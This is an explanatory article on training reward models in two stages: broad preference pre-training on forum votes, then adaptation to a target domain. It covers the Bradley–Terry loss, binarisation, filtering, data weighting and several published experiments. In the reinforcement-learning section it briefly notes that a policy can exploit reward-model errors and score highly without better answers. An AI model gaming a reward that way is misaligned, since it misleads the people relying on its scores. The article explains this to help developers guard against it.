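# Two-stage training of reward models: broad preference pre-training, then adaptation to a target domain

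## Reward models, preference pairs and the two training stages

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score meant to reflect how good people would find the answer. Developers of AI systems such as chatbots use these scores to pick better answers or to train the system to write them. Some tasks do not need a reward model because a short program can check the answer, for example by comparing a sum with the known result or running code against its tests. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that many of the things people care about in an answer do not reduce to simple rules. For qualities that a short program cannot check, such as the tone of a condolence letter, developers train a reward model on people's judgements.

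The judgements usually come as preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers to it, and a mark showing which answer is better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical way of gathering them, used at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. The mark is only relative, so a pair is still informative when both answers are correct or both are wrong.

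Preference pairs from any one subject or group of users (the target domain) tend to be scarce. Developers therefore often train a reward model in two stages, first on a large, broad set of pairs and then on the few they have from the target domain.

### From a language model to a score

A reward model starts as a language model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. For each token, the network computes a hidden state, a list of numbers, often several thousand, that encodes the text up to that point. The final layer of a language model turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *WorldPM* that developers create a reward model by replacing that final layer with a reward head, a linear layer with a single output.

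To score an answer, the reward model takes the prompt and answer as one text and computes the hidden state of the last token. Because the model processes text from left to right, only this token's hidden state can draw on the whole answer. The reward head multiplies each number in that hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. The head is tiny compared with the rest of the network and starts untrained, so almost everything the reward model can do early in training comes from the underlying language model.

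The score has two main uses. One is best-of-n, in which the policy (the language model whose answers are to be improved) generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues mostly used 16 answers when they gathered data this way. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's weights, but it takes n times the computation for every prompt.

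Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point:

total reward = score − λ × KL(policy ‖ initial policy)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed partly because a reward model is only an approximation. Reinforcement learning reinforces high-scoring answers, including those that score well by mistake, and Bai and colleagues warn that the policy may exploit these errors without people judging its answers to be any better. A developer who plans to use a reward model for reinforcement learning should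 therefore look for more than decent average performance.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

A preference pair does not contain a score. Nobody has said that an answer is worth 1.2; somebody has said that it beats another answer. The usual bridge between the two is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that item A beats item B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If the strength is e raised to the power of the score, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores:

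P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair, this means minimising the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice that the annotator made, which works out as the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = log(1 + exp(score of worse answer − score of better answer))

Some papers write the same loss as minus the log of a sigmoid function. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the two forms are identical.

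Suppose a reward model scores one answer 1.2 and another 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model puts the probability that the first answer is better at 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 whichever answer the annotator chose, so a model whose loss stays around 0.69 during training has learned nothing useful.

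The size of the correction also differs. Each pair pushes the two scores apart or together with a force equal to the probability the model assigned to the outcome that contradicts the label. In the example, this is 0.27 when the label agrees with the model and 0.73 when it does not. When the model already ranks a pair correctly, a wrong label therefore changes the scores more than a correct one would. This is a minor problem in a set of millions of pairs but can be a serious one in a set of five hundred.

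Three further properties of the loss matter in practice.

The probability and loss depend only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same probability and loss as 1.2 and 0.2, so a single score means nothing by itself, and raw scores from two reward models are not comparable. This does not affect best-of-n, which only needs the ranking. It also does not affect reinforcement learning methods that compare each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, such as the method Wang and colleagues use.

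The loss also never reaches zero. A pair that the model already ranks correctly with a gap of 1 has a loss of 0.31, and widening the gap to 3 reduces the loss to 0.05. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by widening the gap on pairs the model has already seen, long after the model has stopped learning anything that carries over to new ones. This is one reason to limit the number of passes over the data. According to Lambert, the most common practice is a single pass.

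A reward model also has to reduce everything people value in a response to a single score. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's book, lists what this leaves out: people's preferences change over time, depend on context and framing, have many dimensions, and can be circular. If people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, no three scores can reproduce their choices.

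Context is a problem for anyone with a target domain because it can reverse a preference label. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about the most valuable movies. The asker may want an analysis of acting and cinematography in a film seminar but commercial value in a business meeting, so the same two answers to the same prompt get opposite labels. A reward model that receives only the prompt and the answers can assign only one gap between their scores, and the loss is lowest when that gap matches the proportions of labels in the training data. If nine labels in ten come from film seminars, the model will give the cinematography answer about a 90% probability of being better, even in business meetings, where the other answer is preferred.

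### Language-model pre-training, preference pre-training, adaptation

The full sequence runs like this:

1. Language-model pre-training teaches a network to predict text. Most teams download the result and never carry out this step.
2. Preference pre-training adds the reward head and trains the network on a large, broad set of preference pairs. The product is a general reward model.
3. Adaptation takes the general reward model, head included, and continues training on preference pairs from the target domain.

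Preference pre-training and adaptation normally both use the Bradley–Terry loss. They differ in their data, and often in settings such as the learning rate. The idea of putting a broad round of preference training before the narrow one goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021).

Papers name these stages inconsistently. Cheng and colleagues count the language model as a stage, so they describe a three-stage scheme. They call preference pre-training "general RM fine-tuning" and adaptation "customized RM fine-tuning". *GRAM* (2025) describes a two-stage method, but in its pre-training stage the model learns to generate pairs of responses without preference labels. Liu and colleagues use "two-stage pipeline" to mean a procedure for cleaning data. Before taking advice from a paper on two-stage training, it is worth checking which stages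 it means and whether the first involves preferences.

Training starts with broad preference pairs mostly because millions of them already exist in some form. Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, built about 15 million pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange by pairing answers to the same question and treating the one with more net votes as better. Liu and colleagues pooled 40 million pairs, largely from public data sets, and kept 26 million after curation.

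Preference pairs for the target domain are harder to collect. The smallest set of human preferences to which Wang and colleagues adapted their model had 7,000 pairs. In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled about 39,000 training pairs for Chinese legal tasks, and they got that many by having a language model, GPT-5.2, score the answers against reference solutions instead of asking lawyers. Human labels are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with delivery spread over about six weeks, and expects a good part of the early batches to be discarded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes expert annotation as more expensive and slower than crowdsourcing, but indispensable for tasks such as evaluating medical advice.

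Two-stage training depends on what the broad and target-domain data have in common. A good legal answer has to address the question, avoid contradicting itself and get its facts right, and so does a good answer about cooking. If the reward model can learn these shared qualities from broad pairs, the few expensive target pairs can be used to teach it what is specific to law. The approach may not work if the target domain has little in common with the broad pairs or reverses some of the preferences in them.

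Separating the two stages also helps when preference data is private. Cheng and colleagues note that privacy may prevent the team adapting a reward model from accessing the general preference data it was trained on. A hospital, for example, can adapt a downloaded reward model without seeing the general preference pairs or sharing its own.

### The alternatives

Two-stage training competes with four simpler arrangements, which differ in the pairs they use for training.

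| Option | Trains on broad pairs | Trains on target pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | No | No |
| General reward model left as it is | Yes | No |
| Target-only training | No | Yes |
| Joint training | Yes, in one run with the target pairs | Yes, in the same run |
| Two-stage sequence | Yes, first | Yes, afterwards |

A prompted judge is a general language model that receives the prompt, both answers and written instructions, then generates text stating which answer is better. It needs no reward-model training, and a developer can change its standards by editing the instructions. Its verdict can depend on which answer comes first, so Huang and colleagues run the judge on each pair twice, once in each order, and average the results.

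A general reward model used without adaptation only needs to be downloaded if somebody else has already trained it. Target-only training skips preference pre-training. It adds a reward head to a pre-trained language model and trains the model directly on the target pairs.

Joint training mixes broad and target pairs in one run. The same developer must have both data sets and choose their proportions carefully. If the developer added 7,000 target pairs to 15 million broad ones without adjusting the proportions, only about one in every 2,100 training pairs would come from the target domain.

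Prompted judges and general reward models need no target pairs for training, but some are still needed to test whether they are good enough for the domain. Published comparisons seldom include every option. Huang and colleagues compared prompted judges, general reward models and target-only training on legal tasks, but they trained no joint or two-stage model, so their comparison cannot show whether broad preference data would have produced a better model from the same legal pairs.

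### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on preference pairs held out of training, which is the share of those pairs in which the model gives the better answer the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%.

To test whether preference pre-training helps adaptation, the two-stage model is compared with a model trained only on the same target pairs. Comparing the two-stage model with the unadapted general reward model tests whether adaptation improves on the general model. Both comparisons use held-out target pairs and include the two-stage model, which is probably why people mix them up.

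One training stage can improve accuracy while the other adds nothing. Suppose the general reward model gets 70%, while target-only training and the two-stage model both get 78%. Adaptation then added eight points, and preference pre-training contributed nothing. If instead the general and two-stage models both get 80% and target-only training gets 70%, preference pre-training added ten points and the developer could have skipped adaptation. A report that the two-stage model "beats the baseline" is therefore of little use unless it names the baseline. Neither comparison shows that two stages are the best choice, since a prompted judge or joint training might beat all three models.

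Two-stage training can go wrong through overfitting, forgetting or negative transfer. Overfitting means that the reward model fits accidental features of the target training pairs and so performs worse on held-out target pairs. Forgetting means that adaptation makes the model less accurate on other preferences than the general reward model was. Negative transfer means that preference pre-training leaves the adapted model worse than target-only training would have.

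Overfitting, negative transfer and forgetting require different tests. Developers can detect overfitting by scoring the model on held-out target pairs during training, not just at the end. To detect negative transfer, they also need to train a model on target data alone for comparison. To detect forgetting, they need to score the model on a separate set of broad pairs before and after adaptation, because no number of held-out target pairs will reveal it.

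## Choosing the data and the loss for preference pre-training

Preference pre-training takes millions of pairs, far more than most teams could pay annotators to label. Developers therefore look for sources in which people have already judged texts against each other for other purposes. In 2021 Askell and colleagues used three such sources and described the procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it.

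### Pairs from votes and reverted edits

Askell and colleagues built 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange. They scored each answer as the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounded to the nearest whole number, and added a point if the asker had accepted it. Answers with negative votes scored −1. They then drew two answers with different scores to the same question, and skipped questions that had no such pair. The logarithm removes small differences between popular answers. Without the extra point for acceptance, answers with 20 and 15 upvotes both score 4 and can't form a pair, whereas an answer with 3 upvotes outscores one with 1.

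Reddit supplied another 1.1 million pairs. The two halves of each pair contain the same post and chain of comments, and differ only in the last comment. The half whose last comment has more upvotes counts as better. The team removed deleted comments and comments by bots, and took posts only from a list of Reddit communities that it considered good. It left out AmItheAsshole because posts there overlap with a set of moral judgements that the team wanted to use as a target. This precaution is worth copying, because preference pre-training will look more useful than it is if target examples get into the first stage.

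The third source, Wikipedia, provides preferences through undone edits instead of votes. When editors undo an edit, they often leave a note saying that they suspected vandalism. Each of these notes identifies a pair, with the restored section as the better text and the vandalised section as the worse one. The team collected 1.4 million such pairs. It also trained on a mixture of all three sources, about 70% of which came from Stack Exchange.

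Preference pre-training made one pass over the pairs, in batches of 512, with texts of up to 1,024 tokens. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, stayed constant at a tenth of its value in language-model pre-training. For adaptation, the team lowered it to a hundredth of the language-model value and used batches of 32 pairs.

Askell and colleagues changed one part of the recipe at a time to find out which parts mattered, then adapted the resulting models to several target datasets and compared their accuracy. The targets were Learn to Summarize, in which people ranked summaries of short articles; HellaSwag, in which the task is to pick the most sensible continuation of a described event; and the five parts of Ethics, a collection of short moral scenarios. These are a fairly hard test of transfer because none has much in common with Stack Exchange.

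### Adding a language-modelling loss

The recipe does not use the Bradley–Terry loss alone. The network also keeps practising next-token prediction on the better text of each pair:

total loss = λ × Bradley–Terry loss + μ × language-modelling loss on the better text

The language-modelling loss is low when the network gives a high probability to the tokens that come next. Askell and colleagues set λ and μ to 1 and applied this loss to the whole text, including the question. The network needs its original final layer to predict tokens, so a developer following the recipe has to add the reward head beside that layer instead of replacing it.

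The team compared four starting points for adaptation. In its most detailed published example, the first-stage pairs came from Reddit and the targets were HellaSwag and Learn to Summarize.

| Loss during preference pre-training | Accuracy after adaptation, relative to no preference pre-training |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry only | Higher with few target pairs, lower with many |
| Language modelling only | About the same |
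| Both | Consistently higher |

Language modelling alone made almost no difference, so the benefit of the combination did not come simply from training on more Reddit text. The result for the Bradley–Terry loss alone is more worrying, because most people would try that loss first. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained on it alone picks up trivial features such as the length of a text or the frequency of certain tokens. Longer forum answers tend to get somewhat more votes, so a model can lower its loss quickly by rewarding length, which is useless for judging summaries. Training the model to predict the words of good answers as well may push it towards features that have more to do with language.

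Later measurements fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues split their held-out Stack Exchange pairs by whether the better answer was longer or shorter. Very early in training, their model picked the better answer in 82% of pairs when that answer was longer, but in only 57% when it was shorter. Accuracy on the second group then climbed slowly for the rest of the run.

But Wang and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry loss alone, and their preference pre-training still improved most results after adaptation. They had about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, batches roughly twenty times as large and a newer base model, any of which may have kept the shortcut from doing lasting damage. So the extra loss is probably not essential for a large set from a well-moderated site. For a million pairs from a noisier site, it is an easy precaution. Anyone who leaves it out should test that choice on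 held-out target pairs after adaptation, since accuracy on held-out forum pairs can be high even when the model relies on length.

In a smaller change, Askell and colleagues put a special end-of-context token after every text and attached the reward head, which computes the score, to that token. This raised accuracy both with and without preference pre-training. One likely reason is that a few added words can reverse the meaning of a passage, so without a clear end marker the score has to allow for ways the text might continue. The token only helps if every text has it. The team used the same one in both stages, and anyone who adapts a downloaded reward model needs to find out how its developers marked the end of their texts.

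### Machine-written text as the worse half

In all the pairs described so far, people wrote both texts, but a reward model will mostly score text written by machines. Askell and colleagues therefore built a second Reddit set. They trained a language model of about 3 billion parameters to imitate the better comments, then replaced each worse comment with one the model had written. After adaptation, this set gave clearly better results than the original on HellaSwag, somewhat better results on Learn to Summarize, and mixed results on Ethics.

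A mundane explanation for this pattern is that the reward model has learned to recognise machine text, which would help it on HellaSwag even if it had learned nothing about what people value. A machine wrote every wrong answer in HellaSwag and many of the summaries in Learn to Summarize, while Ethics contains no machine text. Recognising machine text cannot help to separate competing answers in best-of-n or reinforcement learning, because the policy writes all of them. The method is still attractive because it can turn any collection of good human writing into preference pairs, but a developer should test it on target pairs in which both answers come from a model.

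### Turning rankings into good and bad

The change that surprised some of the team was binarisation. An ordinary forum pair records that answer A beat answer B. Askell and colleagues turned each such pair into two new ones:

1. Answer A with the word GOOD in front of it is better than answer A with the word BAD in front of it.
2. Answer B with the word BAD in front of it is better than answer B with the word GOOD in front of it.

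The number of pairs doubles, but the direct comparison between A and B disappears. The model learns only whether each text deserves the label "good". If an answer with 40 votes and an answer with 3 votes have each beaten an answer with none, both count as good, and the model can't learn from these pairs which of the two is better.

Although binarising the pairs discards information, it improved accuracy after adaptation. Averaged over the target sets, the gain over ordinary pairs was about 5 points with 500 target pairs and about 2 points with 5,000, though it varied a good deal from one target to another. All the team's other results use binarised pairs unless otherwise stated.

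Askell and colleagues attribute the gain to the model having less to unlearn. Ordinary pairs teach it a detailed ranking of the forum's answers, from worst to best. If the target domain ranks texts differently, the model has to unlearn that ranking before it can learn a new one, and it has only 500 pairs to do both. Good/bad labels teach a coarser ranking that is easier to change.

They tested the idea on artificial data, where they could control exactly how far two rankings disagreed. The target ranking was a random ordering of the 676 two-letter combinations from AA to ZZ. Each text repeated one combination several times, and the better text in each pair was the one whose combination came earlier in the ranking. They made four scrambled copies of the target ranking by applying 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, pre-trained one model on each copy, and adapted all four models to the target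 ranking. For comparison, they trained one model without the first stage and pre-trained another on good/bad labels, where "good" meant the top half of the target ranking.

A rough calculation suggests that 98% of pairs keep their original order after 10 swaps, 93% after 40, 77% after 160 and 55% after 640. A random order would keep 50%, so the most scrambled copy is almost unrelated to the target.

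The more scrambled the first-stage ranking was, the more target pairs the model needed to reach a given accuracy. With enough scrambling, it needed more pairs than the model that had skipped the first stage. A ranking nearly unrelated to the target was enough to cause this negative transfer, even without being reversed. Good/bad labels worked about as well as the ranking with 40 swaps, which was better than a poorly matched ranking but worse than a closely matched one.

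The experiment supports the claim that conflicting rankings are hard to unlearn. It is a less convincing test of binarisation, because the good/bad labels came from the target ranking itself. They omitted the order within each half, but no top-half item was labelled bad. Forum labels can conflict with the target ranking, since voters may like an answer that is bad in the target domain. A closer test would have binarised the scrambled rankings too. Still, Askell and colleagues give sensible practical advice that the best first-stage set closely resembles the target pairs, and that binarisation is a compromise for the usual case in which no such set is available.

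Wang and colleagues write that they follow the "binary" approach of 2021, but the training they describe uses ordinary pairs with no GOOD or BAD prefix. Their results therefore don't show whether binarisation still helps with models of up to 72 billion parameters, only that a first stage can work without it.

### Choosing a forum

Askell and colleagues used the data available from three sites. Wang and colleagues compared candidate sources first. They collected 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and the question-and-answer site Quora, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on each set, and tested the general reward models on five benchmarks. They also trained one on the mathematics board of Stack Exchange alone. PPE-Human contains choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. In PPE-Objective, one answer is verifiably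 correct. RMB, RewardBench and RM-Bench mix tests of helpfulness, safety, reasoning and resistance to subtle errors. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the unweighted average of the five benchmarks in the last column.

| Source of pairs | PPE-Human | PPE-Objective | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 | 62.8 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
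| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics board only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 71.6 |

Pairs from Stack Exchange give the best score on every benchmark, by about nine points on average. The site is strictly moderated and has few very short replies. A model trained only on pairs from its mathematics board judged general conversation nearly as well as one trained on the whole site. Pairs from the programming board gave similar results, and so did pairs from the more than 170 remaining boards. The subject of the first-stage pairs seems to matter less than how carefully voters had read the answers.

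Wang and colleagues compared the forums before adaptation, and the best source for a general reward model may not be the best starting point for a particular domain. Agreement with Chatbot Arena users never rose above 63%, so even the best forum's data captured only part of what those users wanted. Much of the gap comes from RewardBench. Liu and colleagues evaluated 31 open reward models and found that raising the RewardBench score from about 80% to above 90% did not reliably improve results elsewhere. Stack Exchange also leads on the other four benchmarks, so its first place looks secure, but a developer who compares sources should use several tests.

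Wang and colleagues found that pairs with a wide gap in votes were, on average, about as useful for training as pairs with a narrow gap. They trained separate models on pairs with gaps of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and 11 or more votes, and the four models' average scores over the five benchmarks were within about one point of each other. Pairs with the narrowest gap gave the worst result on RewardBench and the best on RM-Bench. There is therefore little reason to discard close votes on Stack Exchange. Usable pairs are also scarcer than the site's size suggests, because most posts have only one reply and many replies have no votes.

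For the full run, the team made one pass over the 15 million pairs with a learning rate of 0.000003, batches of 10,000 pairs and texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.00001 gave similar results. The team reports that larger batches work better, with gains continuing up to 40,000 pairs per batch. But every run in that comparison had 256 steps, so the run with the largest batches used 16 times as many pairs as the run with the smallest. The gain may come as much from the additional data as from the batch size.

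### Filtering and relabelling

Some forum votes reflect jokes, grudges or mistakes, and Wang and colleagues initially put a lot of work into removing them. They scored forum pairs with an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model and dropped every pair in which the answer with fewer votes scored higher. With Quora data, this filtering raised accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4% on RewardBench and from 66.1% to 76.1% on RMB. With Stack Exchange data, it made little difference. Accuracy rose from 84.4% to 84.9% on RewardBench and fell slightly on RMB, and the only notable gain was two points on PPE-Objective.

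They also trained models on the pairs that the filter would have removed. If those labels were random noise, the models should score about 50%. A model trained on the pairs the filter rejected most strongly scored 15.8% on RewardBench, so it had learned a consistent preference opposite to the benchmark's. Wang and colleagues conclude that the discarded votes are real preferences rather than noise, and that filtering mainly trains the new model to copy the old model's preferences. They kept all their pairs.

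The argument is only half convincing. Any set of pairs selected for contradicting a good reward model will teach the opposite of that model, whether the voters were thoughtful or careless, so the result doesn't show whether the votes reflect taste or noise. On PPE-Objective, the model trained on the most firmly rejected pairs picked the correct answer only 35% of the time, so those votes are no use to a developer who needs correct answers, whatever the voters intended. Filtering looks worthwhile for a loosely moderated source and mostly unnecessary for Stack Exchange.

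Liu and colleagues went the other way and made curation the centre of their work. The work on their pool of 40 million pairs started with a round that involved people:

1. A language model describes each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what the user probably wants, and how to judge this particular pair.
2. Human annotators check a small set of pairs against a written protocol. They may use search engines and language models, and they test code by having a model run it, but the final decision is theirs.
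3. The team trains a reward model on pairs with machine labels and tests it on the pairs that people have checked.
4. For each checked pair, the team retrieves similar unchecked pairs from the pool. A pair that the reward model got wrong brings in eight of them, and one that it got right with 90% confidence brings in one.
5. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in front of them as examples, and the team combines their verdicts.

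Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. People did not check the tens of millions that remained. Instead, the best reward model so far and another trained only on human-checked pairs were used to determine which labels to accept and which to recheck with language models.

The eight reward models trained on the remaining 26 million pairs use the plain Bradley–Terry loss and have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for an earlier open reward model with 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the data as well as its quantity. The objection about inherited tastes also applies to their data, since their last step keeps the labels that match a reward model's predictions, although people shaped those predictions in the earlier rounds. The benchmark results are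 also for general reward models, before adaptation to any domain. Still, the models are public, and a team with a modest budget would probably do better to download one than to build its own first stage from forum votes.

### Letting the target pairs choose the broad ones

Forum comparisons and curation both aim at pairs that are good in general. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, ask which broad pairs are good for one particular target. They give every broad pair a weight and minimise the weighted sum of the losses:

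weighted loss = sum over all pairs of (weight of the pair × Bradley–Terry loss of the pair)

Each broad pair starts with a weight of 1. After some training, the method measures the loss on a small set of target pairs and calculates how giving each broad pair slightly more or less weight would have changed that loss. It raises the weights of pairs that helped, lowers the weights of pairs that hurt, and continues training. The target pairs affect the weights, but the reward model does not train on them.

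The broad set consisted of about 156,000 choices by users of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), and the target set consisted of science, mathematics and programming pairs. When all broad pairs were weighted equally, a reward model with half a billion parameters had a loss of 0.663 on held-out target pairs. Giving both answers equal scores yields a loss of 0.69, so the model had learned almost nothing about the target domain from the broad pairs. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. Keeping only the pairs that looked most useful worked less well. Driss and colleagues noticed that strict selection favoured pairs in which the longer answer won, which reintroduces the shortcut found in the 2021 recipe.

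The same paper tests cheap labels from a language model, comparing 110,000 Arena pairs judged by Gemini 3 Flash with 45,000 pairs labelled by people. With equal weights, the human-labelled pairs alone produced a better reward model than either the machine-labelled pairs or the two sets together. With learned weights, the combined set produced the best model of the three. Developers who add machine labels to a first-stage set should check that the labels improve the reward model.

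Adaptation cannot always repair what the first stage got wrong. Driss and colleagues prove this for linear regression with fewer target examples than features, where the broad labels are slightly wrong for half of the possible inputs. Pre-training on all the broad examples makes the model rely on features that are unrelated to the target. The target examples are too few to remove this dependence, so some error remains however much broad data there is. Choosing broad examples by their effect on the target loss brings the error to zero in the limit. The proof assumes a perfect search over subsets and a far simpler model than a neural network, so it shows that this failure is possible but not how common it is. The result is consistent with the scrambled rankings, where adaptation was also slow to undo the effects of a poor first stage.

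Weighting requires the broad pairs themselves, so a developer who starts from a downloaded reward model cannot use it. It also requires new weights for each new domain and a lot of computation. Driss and colleagues reduced the computation by using the small model to learn a rule that predicts a pair's weight from a numerical summary of its text. They then applied the rule unchanged to reward models of up to 7 billion parameters and to pairs that were not used to learn it, and it still beat equal weights.

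### Pre-training without preferences

Another way to get enough data is to drop the preference labels from the first stage. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. Their method, POLAR, trains a reward model to tell which of two texts comes from the same language model as a third.

The procedure takes the opening of a document and picks two language models at random from a large pool. One model writes two continuations, the first of which serves as the reference, and the other model writes one. The reward model scores each of the two remaining continuations after reading it with the opening and the reference. The usual Bradley–Terry loss trains it to give a higher score to the continuation from the model that wrote the reference. Nobody has to judge which text is better, so only computing power limits the amount of data. Dou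 and colleagues generated 3.6 trillion tokens with 184 models, including 78 intermediate versions of a single model. The 15 million Stack Exchange pairs of Wang and colleagues come to about 30 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of that.

Such a reward model has learned to score an answer's similarity to a reference answer, and adaptation makes that score reflect human preference. Annotators rank three answers to the same prompt. The best becomes the reference, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst. After adaptation, a high score means that an answer resembles one that people consider excellent.

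Dou and colleagues tested the value of the first stage by using their 7-billion-parameter reward model to train a policy with reinforcement learning. The policy's average score over 20 benchmarks rose from 56.5 to 63.2. It reached 60.8 when the reward model had skipped the first stage, and 59.7 when the reward model also worked without references. The first stage contributed about 2.4 points of the 6.7-point gain. The reward model without the first stage was competitive on ordinary tests of preference accuracy, so a developer who looked only at those tests could have missed the benefit.

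The drawback is that POLAR needs a reference answer every time it scores something. For training a policy on a fixed list of prompts, people or a stronger model can write the references in advance. POLAR is poorly suited to best-of-n on live user questions, where no excellent answer exists yet. Dou and colleagues report early signs that a reference from a different prompt with similar reasoning may work, which would remove much of this drawback, but they have not yet tested this systematically.

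## What the first stage adds over target-only training

In 2021, Askell and colleagues compared two-stage training with target-only training for models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The first stage used their mixture of Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia pairs, and they averaged the results over Learn to Summarize, HellaSwag and the five parts of Ethics.

With 500 target pairs, the first stage markedly raised accuracy in models above roughly 1 billion parameters but had no visible effect on smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. The largest model benefited most when it had fewer than about 10,000 target pairs, although the first stage often raised its final accuracy too.

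The gain probably shrinks because, with enough target pairs, a model can learn from them much of what it would have learned from the forum votes. The size threshold is harder to explain, and above it the gain doesn't always keep growing with model size. In experiments by Dou and colleagues, whose first stage uses no preference labels, that stage raised the policy's benchmark average by a little over 3 points with a reward model of 1.8 billion parameters and by 2.4 points with one of 7 billion.

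A model's accuracy on forum pairs does not reliably indicate how much it gains from the first stage. Askell and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter model had a higher loss on held-out forum pairs than expected from the trend in smaller models, for reasons the team could not identify. It still gained more from the first stage than the smaller models did.

### Four simulated groups of users

The 2021 targets were mostly tests with one accepted answer. Cheng and colleagues wanted to know whether a general first stage also helps when groups of people prefer different answers to the same question. Collecting preferences from several professions would have been expensive, so they simulated the preferences with ChatGPT.

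ChatGPT answered 13,000 instructions from the public Alpaca training set in four roles, each standing for a domain. The roles were an experienced researcher (academy), a corporate manager (business), a poet (literature and art) and a talk-show host (entertainment). The original Alpaca answer served as a fifth, neutral one. In each domain, the answer written in that domain's role was automatically labelled better than the other four, without anyone comparing them. This produced 52,000 comparisons per domain, of which 5% were for testing.

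The base model was LLaMA-7B. For the general stage, the team used about 91,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. A larger version added two other public sets, for under 200,000 pairs in total. The table gives percent accuracy on held-out pairs from each domain.

| General stage | Academy | Business | Entertainment | Literature and art | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.87 | 72.33 | 85.27 | 80.11 | 77.89 |
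| Helpfulness and harmlessness pairs | 80.94 | 78.16 | 88.29 | 84.91 | 83.07 |
| All general pairs | 81.39 | 76.00 | 87.61 | 83.62 | 82.16 |

The general stage improved results in every domain, by 5.2 points on average. Doubling the broad data reduced the average gain by almost a point, but it helped the model keep its general accuracy during adaptation. The gain also depended on the starting language model. Without the general stage, Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA trained to imitate answers from GPT-3, did as well as LLaMA, but the stage improved it by only 2.4 points.

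The experiment is weaker evidence about preferences than the table suggests, because the instructions to ChatGPT were mostly about style. ChatGPT had to sound rational and rigorous as the researcher, decisive and passionate as the manager, and funny as the host, and each role came with sample sentences. A reward model can therefore get most labels right by recognising a joke or a line of verse, without learning which answer a manager would find more useful. The scores fit this interpretation. Entertainment, which has the most distinctive style, is the easiest domain even without the general stage, while academy and business, whose answers have very similar readability scores, are the hardest.

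It is also hard to see how judgements about harmlessness would help a model recognise a poet. A simpler explanation is that the target-only model had not finished learning. Its reward head started untrained, the learning rate was only 0.000001, and training stopped after one pass. The two-stage model had already spent a full pass on other pairs learning to produce useful scores. A longer target-only run would have shown how much of the 5.2 points was due to undertraining.

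### How general ability grows with forum data

Wang and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on their 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. They measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets during training, and the general reward model's results varied with the kind of test.

| Kind of test | What separates the two answers | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
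|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | The worse answer reads well but has a planted error, misses the point or is incomplete | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Objective (6 sets) | One answer is verifiably correct | No improvement on any set | Falls slightly on two sets, rises on some harder ones | Falls on all six |
| Subjective (3 sets) | People or GPT-4 liked one answer more | No steady fall | No steady fall | No steady fall |

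Where the loss falls, it roughly follows a power law, so each doubling of the data cuts it by about the same proportion, whether from 500,000 to 1 million pairs or from 5 to 10 million. The adversarial result is the most useful one for reinforcement learning, where a policy can exploit the kinds of errors that adversarial tests look for.

The general stage works on objective tests only if the language model is large enough. These tests cover programming, mathematics, difficult exam questions and instructions that a program can check. Forum votes on a physics answer give some indication of whether it is correct, but a model can use them only if it has learned some physics. The smallest model had apparently learned too little. This may also partly explain the threshold that Askell and colleagues saw.

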